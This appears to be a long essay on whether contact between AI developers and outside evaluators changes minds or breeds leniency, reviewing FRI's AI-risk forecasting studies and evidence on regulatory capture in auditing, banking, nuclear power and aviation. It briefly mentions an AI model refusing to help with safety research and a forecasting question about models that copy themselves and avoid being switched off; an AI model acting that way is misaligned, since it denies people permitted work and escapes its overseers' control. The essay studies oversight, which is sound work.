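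Groups that already lean one way may become more extreme because most of the arguments their members think of favor that side. Members may also go along with the others to win their approval. Becoming more extreme isn't always a mistake, since pooling independent evidence can justify it. But on a factual question, such as how serious climate change is, groups in two cities that hear different arguments and move in opposite directions can't both be getting closer to the truth.

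James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and their colleagues designed their discussions to avoid this. For America in One Room, in September 2019, they brought about 500 registered voters from across the United States together near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Compared with similar voters who stayed at home, the Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most and felt more warmly towards each other.

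The two designs differ in several ways besides who took part. The groups in Texas had trained moderators, who made sure that everyone could speak, and briefing materials that people on different sides had checked. Participants also questioned experts who disagreed with each other. At the end they filled in private questionnaires and did not have to agree on a group answer, so they were under less pressure to conform. Because the projects differed in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which feature mattered most. Fishkin's participants were also ordinary voters, many of whom had probably never heard the other side's best arguments on some of these subjects, whereas AI safety researchers usually have.

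Even with regular contact, a developer's safety team and an evaluator's staff spend most of their working time among their own colleagues, in groups more like those in Colorado. If an evaluator's staff discuss a model before writing down what they think, their opinions could stop being independent before they meet the developer. A simple precaution is for each person to record an estimate privately before the discussion. A joint statement at the end of a review carries the same risk for both organisations, because having to agree on a text puts pressure on anyone who still has doubts.

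### The forecasting tournament of 2022

FRI first tried to bring together people with opposing views on AI risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to a post by FRI and Bridget Williams. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events within a year or two. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or existential risk in general.

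The participants worked in teams and went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that FRI offered them cash prizes both for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this mostly didn't happen.

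The disagreement was especially large on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI causing a catastrophe, including extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about what AI could do in the next few years, so their short-term expectations could not explain much of this difference.

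Readers suggested that so few people had changed their minds because participants had dozens of other questions to answer, discussion in some teams had died down, and few people had been there to make a strong case for AI risk. If these explanations were right, a smaller and more intensive project would bring the two sides closer.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

FRI ran that project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers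 and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

FRI picked people who explained their reasoning well and seemed likely to cooperate. It paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some chose to work longer without pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The project had several parts:

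- The sceptics began by reading the case for taking AI risk seriously, including a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.
- Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.
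- Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each summarised the other's view, and then they looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk.
- Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of the best into questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour.

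The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Participants estimated the probability at the start and at the end.

| | Start: median | End: median | Start: mean | End: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
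| **Concerned group** | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought that AI might take control without causing a catastrophe as FRI defined it, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

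So eight weeks of discussion probably persuaded very few people. Without a comparison group of people who did not take part over the same two months, we can't tell how much of even this small change came from the project. The result is also evidence against the theory that sceptics simply haven't read the arguments. The sceptics did more reading and spent more than twice as many hours on the project than the other group, and their typical estimate was still about one in a thousand.

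The gap also depends on the wording of the question. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 1% and the concerned group gave 32%. That 32-fold gap is still large, but the gap for existential catastrophe was 250-fold at the start of the project. Part of the original dispute was therefore about how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places. A developer and an evaluator who disagree about "catastrophic risk" might similarly be thinking of different catastrophes.

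### What would change their minds

A good crux is a question whose answer would bring two people closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give an idealised example. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. Both believe that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the boom, which Alice considers 1% likely and Bob 44% likely. By the end of 2030 they would know whether it had happened, and their estimates of the extinction risk would be nearly the same.

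The project found no crux like that. The best crux it found was whether METR, or an organisation with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or roughly 5%.

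The table gives the median answers to some of the more informative questions. For comparison, the concerned group's estimate was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
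| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The typical superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

A finding of dangerous abilities would raise the typical sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold. The concerned group's estimate would stay at 25%, because many of them already expected such abilities, but it would fall to about 23% if no evaluator had found them by the deadline. On these figures, a positive finding would barely reduce the gap in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates would fall from 250 to 25. Anyone claiming that a developer and an evaluator have converged on a small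 risk should therefore say in advance which measure they will use.

The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise the estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Their reluctance to name a likely event that would alarm them therefore came partly from arithmetic rather than stubbornness. The same applies to a developer that is very confident that a model is safe, but an evaluator can still ask the developer which unlikely results would make it much more worried.

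For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have become much less worried if well-known alignment researchers became less worried, but this wouldn't have changed the sceptics' median forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect experts they trust to change their minds only for a good reason, but participants may also have wanted to agree with their own side.

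Apart from this, the two groups' top questions had little in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technologies capable of killing everyone, and whether AI systems would seek power. Answering one group's questions would therefore do little to persuade the other. An evaluator could spend weeks on a test that resolves its own main doubt without changing the developer's mind, so before choosing a test, it makes sense to ask both sides what they would conclude from each possible result.

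Vague or easily satisfied questions were of little use. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their final goals. But a question about whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of this had no value to the typical member of either group. One participant thought such a demonstration wouldn't be hard to produce, and another objected that the answer depended entirely on who was judging. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the two sides imagined different things when they read the same question. A worried person who read that an AI had resisted being shut down might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture something that only technically met the definition.

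### What the two groups learned about each other

The participants could explain each other's views. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked them for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' main points: many unlikely things would all have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and most arguments for the danger are theoretical. The sceptics also knew that the concerned group was worried about the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives for developers to be careless.

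Relations between the groups were mostly good. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them, and listing someone's arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding, since you can know that a person thinks alignment is hard without grasping why this alarms them so much. But simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain a 250-fold difference.

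Rosenberg and colleagues found less disagreement when they asked about the longer term. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the groups differed greatly about timing. The median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

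The two groups also started from different ideas about how to predict the future. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group trusted such arguments more, and often began from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large mammals. Neither starting point is specific to AI, and eight weeks of discussing AI did little to change them. It is hard to say whether this is a deep disagreement, of the kind that philosophers doubt argument can resolve, though the sceptics did name demonstrations that would have shifted their views.

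Many sceptics also found their own estimates worryingly high. One said that for their group "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Some people in both groups put the risk above the level at which they wanted governments or companies to act, so they could have supported the same safeguards while still disagreeing about the probability.

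### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts were made in 2022 and 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since scored some of the older ones. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of AI models' knowledge, mathematics and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

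Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so the scores don't show that the experts were also right about the long-term danger. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 or $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it actually cost $7.50. Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending existing trends.

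The institute found no significant relationship between how accurate people had been on short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term disaster was, so, at least for now, this accuracy doesn't offer a neutral way to decide whose judgement deserves more weight. Answers to the next large group of questions are due in 2030. A developer and an evaluator could build a more useful record faster by predicting test results that arrive within weeks. If one of them repeatedly predicted correctly how models would behave in the next test, the other would have good reason to trust its judgement about similar tests, but less reason to trust its estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

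In many cases, AI progressed faster than either group expected, so participants who had moved towards their opponents' forecasts in 2022 would still have underestimated it. Across the tournament as a whole, though, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so a group can benefit from its members' different opinions even if none of them are persuaded to change.

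### Adversarial collaboration among scientists

FRI's participants exchanged arguments, but they couldn't run an experiment to find out what will happen by 2100. In most adversarial collaborations, scientists with conflicting theories design and run a study together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects. Tetlock also co-wrote FRI's study and has long promoted the method.

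Some participants said they had changed their minds and others said they had not, but few gave up their original theory. More often, they learned under what conditions each side's theory held. One participant thought that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". One said their team had found that one of its own analytical choices had partly caused its conflict with the existing model. Another said the data had supported their team and the other side had been "slow to come around".

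Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, because they had to discuss every choice of method at length. But conflicts were generally minor, and many participants thought that having to justify their choices had improved the research. Some teams avoided arguments by leaving the analysis to a neutral co-author. This would be sensible for a developer and an evaluator who each suspect that the other will choose a scoring rule that favors its own case.

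These results are encouraging, but they come from a favourable sample. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. The sample therefore leaves out scientists who refused to start or who gave up halfway, perhaps after a quarrel. Participants also judged their own changes of mind, and the experiments on capital punishment showed that such judgments are unreliable.

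### Organisations with money and reputation at stake

FRI's participants had little to lose by changing their minds. They were paid by the hour whatever they concluded, appeared in the published report under false names and had no product to release. A developer that raises its public risk estimate may have to delay a model, explain itself to investors and answer questions from regulators. An evaluator that lowers its estimate may look as if it has lost its independence from the developer. Both therefore have reasons to keep their official positions even after some of their staff have changed their minds. Researchers could check for this by asking individual employees on each side for anonymous estimates before and after a review.

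Other incentives push towards agreement, since the evaluator needs access and the developer needs a credible endorsement. None of FRI's participants depended on their opponents in this way. Their continued disagreement is therefore good evidence that discussion alone doesn't lead people to agree about long-term AI risk, but weaker evidence about what two organisations would say in public if one needed something from the other.

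Unlike FRI's participants, developers and evaluators also have a model to test. The dispute about whether Claude refused to help with safety research ended after both sides measured the refusals, and such questions are much more like the scientists' joint experiments than like forecasts for 2100. The sceptics in FRI's study said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, and evaluators can supply such demonstrations if the abilities exist. I therefore expect that contact will fairly often produce agreement on what a particular model does, sometimes on how to test models, and rarely on the overall chance of catastrophe.

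Who delivers the evidence may matter as well. Each group in FRI's study expected to learn most from people like themselves, so a developer's engineers might take an alarming result more seriously if a colleague had helped to produce it. Likewise, an evaluator might take a reassuring result more seriously if its own staff had helped to produce it. Joint teams would help in both cases, and so would a second evaluator that repeats the first one's work. But people on a joint team may also grow attached to each other, as Mousa's footballers did, and the developer would still decide how long the evaluator could stay.

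## Do inspectors who work closely with a company become too lenient?

An evaluator that spends months alongside a developer's staff might come to agree with them for reasons unrelated to the model, such as wanting to keep its access or having started to see things their way. This is called capture, and it has been a concern in other industries for much longer than in AI. Evidence from those industries suggests that inspectors most reliably become lenient when the company chooses and pays them. There is less evidence that working closely with a company has the same effect, and when one group of American lenders lost nearly all its supervisors, the lenders took much bigger risks.

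### How an inspector becomes lenient

Researchers have studied these pressures most closely in accounting. US law requires publicly traded companies to have outside accountants check their financial reports, but the company hires and pays them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that this arrangement makes real independence almost impossible. A company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large accounting firm can survive losing one client, but the career of the partner in charge may depend on keeping that client. By 1999 the major firms also earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing, which they could sell to the companies they audited.

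Moore and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is rare. They describe "moral seduction", in which the pressure to slant a conclusion builds so gradually that most professionals don't notice it. In their example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would mean explaining why the earlier practice was acceptable. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are hiding the problem together. An evaluator that reviews a developer's risk report every year could face a milder version of this. If it accepted a weak argument about monitoring last year, it can't reject the same argument now without admitting a mistake.

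People are also more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. Auditors are vulnerable to this because they check accounts the client wrote, and so are reviewers of developers' risk reports. An evaluator could protect itself by writing down its own risk estimate before it reads the developer's.

Inspectors may be lenient without meaning to be. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. But the laboratory setting left out the risk of lawsuits and lost reputation that real auditors face, and the evidence from real audits is less clear. Moore and colleagues acknowledge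 that studies of consulting fees have conflicting results, and that there is only indirect evidence that a client's power to fire its auditor makes audits worse.

Evidence is also mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job makes inspectors lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which is hard to explain if banks hire them as a reward for leniency. Banks may prefer demanding examiners because they know what other demanding examiners will look for. AI developers might similarly want to hire the evaluators who found the most problems.

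### Changing who pays the inspector

The best evidence about payment comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors have little time on these visits to grow attached to anyone at the plant, but a factory could choose an auditor it expected to be lenient.

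Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, suspected that auditors were skipping some measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. The scheme had safeguards on paper. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

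Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
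- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors had also placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, where a reading looks compliant without looking suspiciously good, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

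The results for all pollutants together show how much the new rules changed:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If all the auditors' errors favoured the factories, about a third of the readings they reported as clean under the old rules were really over the limit, compared with about one in twelve under the new rules.

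Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, where someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think plants cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to reach a regulator that could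 punish them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An accurate report on an AI model may achieve less if nobody who reads it can penalise the developer.

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers had not randomised the timing of that change. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor subject only to back-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency when looking for the next client. Random assignment alone might not stop an auditor from inventing measurements that the fee did not cover. AI evaluators who refuse fees from developers remove only one of these pressures, since the developer still chooses whom to let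 in.

### Examiners inside banks

A bank cannot choose or fire its government examiners, so they provide a better test of whether closeness itself causes leniency. Regulators have traditionally kept teams of examiners at the largest US banks all year round. The examiners read internal risk reports, meet managers, study selected parts of the business in depth, and give the bank a confidential rating and a list of problems to fix. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to these examiners.

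The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which supervises several of the biggest banks, twice asked the former banker David Beim to study its examiners. In 1997 he recommended that they spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and monitor them continuously instead of relying on one year-end examination, according to Common Dreams (2014). His second inquiry, in 2009, followed a financial crisis that the examiners had failed to prevent. Beim's team felt free to be blunt because the New York Fed intended to keep the report confidential.

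The 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Decisions required so much internal agreement that warnings weakened on their way up. One supervisor reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim urged the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up and to protect them when they did.

In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on in September 2014. In one conversation, a senior examiner described a Goldman deal with a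 Spanish bank as "legal but shady", but the team questioned Goldman about it only gently. The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

The law professor Robert Hockett (2014) connected the two episodes in testimony to the Senate that November, discussing whether the New York Fed had fallen short in carrying out recommendations like Beim's. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*, a senator also recalled a Fed official saying in 2011 that better rules would help only if day-to-day supervision was done well. The senator thought the former employees' accounts suggested a return to "business as usual".

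Both episodes are evidence that examiners were deferential, but not that working inside banks made them so. Fear of superiors and a search for consensus could also weaken examiners who never left the New York Fed's building. Segarra disagreed with her colleagues and managers as much as with Goldman. Managers at an evaluation organization could similarly tone down a finding to keep a developer's goodwill, even if their evaluators stationed at the developer wanted to publish it.

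### When the supervisors left

In 1983, savings and loan associations in five US states lost most of their supervisors when a regional office moved. These associations, or thrifts, mainly lent people money to buy homes, and regional government-sponsored banks supervised them. The office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, officially for the better transport links. Most of its supervisory staff resigned instead of moving, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

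The rules did not change, so Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, could estimate the effect of supervision separately from that of regulation. They compared federally chartered thrifts in these five states with similar thrifts elsewhere. Thrifts without normal supervision increased their risky property investments, as a share of total assets, by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than the comparison thrifts, and by over 7 points more by the end of 1985. Thrifts' official net worth averaged only about 3.5% of assets by then, so losing half of this extra 7% would have left a typical thrift with no net worth.

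The move coincided with falling oil prices, which hurt Texas and Louisiana in particular. To rule out oil as the explanation, Kandrac and Schlusche compared thrifts in Arkansas with those in neighbouring Missouri, since neither state depended much on oil, and found the same pattern. Commercial banks in the affected region, which had a different supervisor, did not show it. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also reports that failures became more likely and more expensive, partly because the authorities took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

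At the start of 1986, other regions agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort, and the growth in risky investments stopped. The newcomers had no earlier relationship with these thrifts, so inspectors evidently don't need one to restrain a company. Kandrac and Schlusche think it plausible that inside knowledge would have made the newcomers even more effective. None of them was based inside a thrift, though, so the episode supports having enough supervisors but offers little evidence about where to place them.

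Outsiders can also be stricter about the same bank. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many US banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. A bank examined only by its state supervisor would therefore have looked safer than it did when both examined it. State supervisors may worry more about harming the local economy, or they may have fewer resources.

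### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each site normally has at least two inspectors. They can walk around the plant freely, watch staff carry out tests and follow the plant's daily meetings, so they often learn of a fault on the day it appears. The government pays them, and they are not allowed to own shares in the companies they regulate.

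The NRC has traditionally moved its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. This keeps their relationships with the plant's staff from lasting even longer, but it also removes inspectors who know the plant's history and practices. The seven-year limit seems to be a compromise between those two concerns and is not based on an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows why rotating inspectors between plants may not be enough to prevent leniency. In March 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's resident inspectors had not found the hole. The previous autumn, NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant by the end of the year and look for cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February.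 The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an earlier shutdown had strongly influenced the agency. The officials who made that decision worked at NRC headquarters, so long friendship with the plant's staff is unlikely to explain it.

### Judging engineers instead of aircraft

Inspectors also depend on companies because the companies understand the technology better. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft makers to do much of the work of certifying new designs on its behalf. In *Trust and Technology* (2010), the sociologist John Downer argues that some of this dependence, which critics often call capture, is unavoidable. Somebody has to judge, for instance, whether a ground test is similar enough to real flight. Rules can't settle this completely, and the people best able to judge are those who have spent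 years working on the aircraft. They have what Downer calls tacit knowledge, which is skill and understanding that people can't fully write down.

According to Downer, regulators respond by judging the engineers instead of the technology. They can ask whether an engineer has enough experience, has been right before and admits to problems. An AI evaluator does something similar when it can't verify that training logs are complete and has to decide whether to believe the researcher who supplied them. But his argument is weaker where outsiders can run decisive tests of their own. Trusting an engineer also requires knowing what pressure the engineer is under.

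The Boeing 737 MAX exposed this last problem. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused the flight-control system MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had once dealt mainly with individual engineers it chose itself, but by then Boeing ran its own certification organisation, in which about 1,500 employees worked under the FAA's authority and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

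A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that some of these employees had known of safety concerns that never reached the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development and did not explain the change clearly enough in the documents it gave the FAA.

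Leniency was only part of the failure, because FAA engineers couldn't object to a design change they didn't know about. According to Downer, the FAA was relying on Boeing engineers it no longer knew well, and Boeing's managers had more influence over them than the FAA did. More contact with those Boeing engineers might have helped, even if the FAA's senior officials were already too close to Boeing's. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

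### What only close contact provides

Inspectors who never visit have to rely on what a company writes down. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides on bank supervision, summarises research finding that examiners' ratings mostly reflected public data but also contained insight that outsiders lacked. On-site examinations and physical proximity made the ratings more informative. The slides also cite evidence that supervisors usually identify troubled banks before they fail and that examinations make banks recognise losses sooner. An evaluator inside an AI developer might likewise hear staff argue about a strange result weeks before it appeared in a report.

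Companies and their staff may also volunteer bad news to inspectors they trust. US pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. Since 1976 they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also offers limited protection from penalties to pilots who report. Trust here depends on separating the people who collect reports from those who enforce the rules.

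Inspectors who trust a company can become too lenient with it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA under a voluntary disclosure programme that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. The programme protects airlines from penalties if they stop the violation immediately. Southwest instead kept flying the aircraft for several days, and the FAA supervisor responsible for the airline allowed it. He had a close relationship with Southwest's compliance manager, who had previously worked for the FAA. Two other FAA inspectors exposed what had happened, and the FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

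Disclosure seems to work better when there is also some enforcement. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that US industrial facilities were more likely to report their own environmental violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. A developer may similarly be more open with an evaluator that could find the problem anyway. An evaluator who wants early warnings can therefore be friendly and still check the developer's statements.

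### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Most industries combine several safeguards, and they have tested some of them much better than others.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it reduces leniency or risk |
|---|---|
| A third party assigns and pays the inspector | Strong as part of a package. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the parts. |
| Independent checks of a random sample | Strong as part of the same package. |
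| Pay that depends on accuracy | Suggestive. Reports changed when it began, but the timing was not random. |
| Enough inspectors | Good. Kandrac and Schlusche found more risk-taking when most supervisors left. |
| Occasional review by outsiders | Fairly good. Newcomers halted the thrifts' risk-taking, and federal supervisors were stricter than state ones. |
| Limits on how long an inspector stays | Mixed, and specific limits such as seven years are customary. |
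| Restrictions on taking jobs with the company | Mostly customary. Studies of inspectors' careers disagree. |
| Public disclosure of conflicts of interest | Weak, and disclosure may even make advice more biased. |

The evidence on time limits is mixed partly because inspectors need time to learn. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found that companies' financial reports were worse when an accounting firm had served the company for only two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, and were no worse after nine or more. But in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply large brands, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that teams reported fewer violations if a member had inspected the same factory before. Repeat visits may make inspectors lenient, but the factories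 may also have fixed the problems found the first time.

One way to reconcile these results is to keep the organisation and rotate the individuals. The US accounting reforms of 2002 required a new lead partner every five years but let the company keep its accounting firm. Moore and colleagues consider that insufficient, because the firm still wants to keep the client. Rotation would also be difficult for a small AI evaluator, which may have only two or three people who understand a developer's training system and would lose much of its expertise by moving them.

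Disclosure is a popular remedy for conflicts of interest, perhaps because it is easy, but it doesn't remove their influence. From 2000, US companies had to publish what they paid their auditors for other services, but this did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom soon afterwards. In the experiments in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An evaluator should still disclose its ties to a developer, since readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about.

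A safeguard can also fail because people ignore it. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal group for upholding professional standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron. Moore and colleagues suggest making inspectors answer to experts they respect and whose opinions they can't easily guess. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to find reasons to say it.

AI evaluators could copy Gujarat's back-checks most easily for evaluations that involve measurement. A second organisation could rerun a random fifth of the tests, without the first evaluator knowing which, and compare the results. This would reveal careless or generous counting, but not whether the evaluator had too readily accepted an explanation from the developer's engineers. To check that, someone who has never worked with those engineers would need to read the same evidence and write down a conclusion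 before seeing the evaluator's.

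## Did repeated reviews bring METR and Anthropic closer together?

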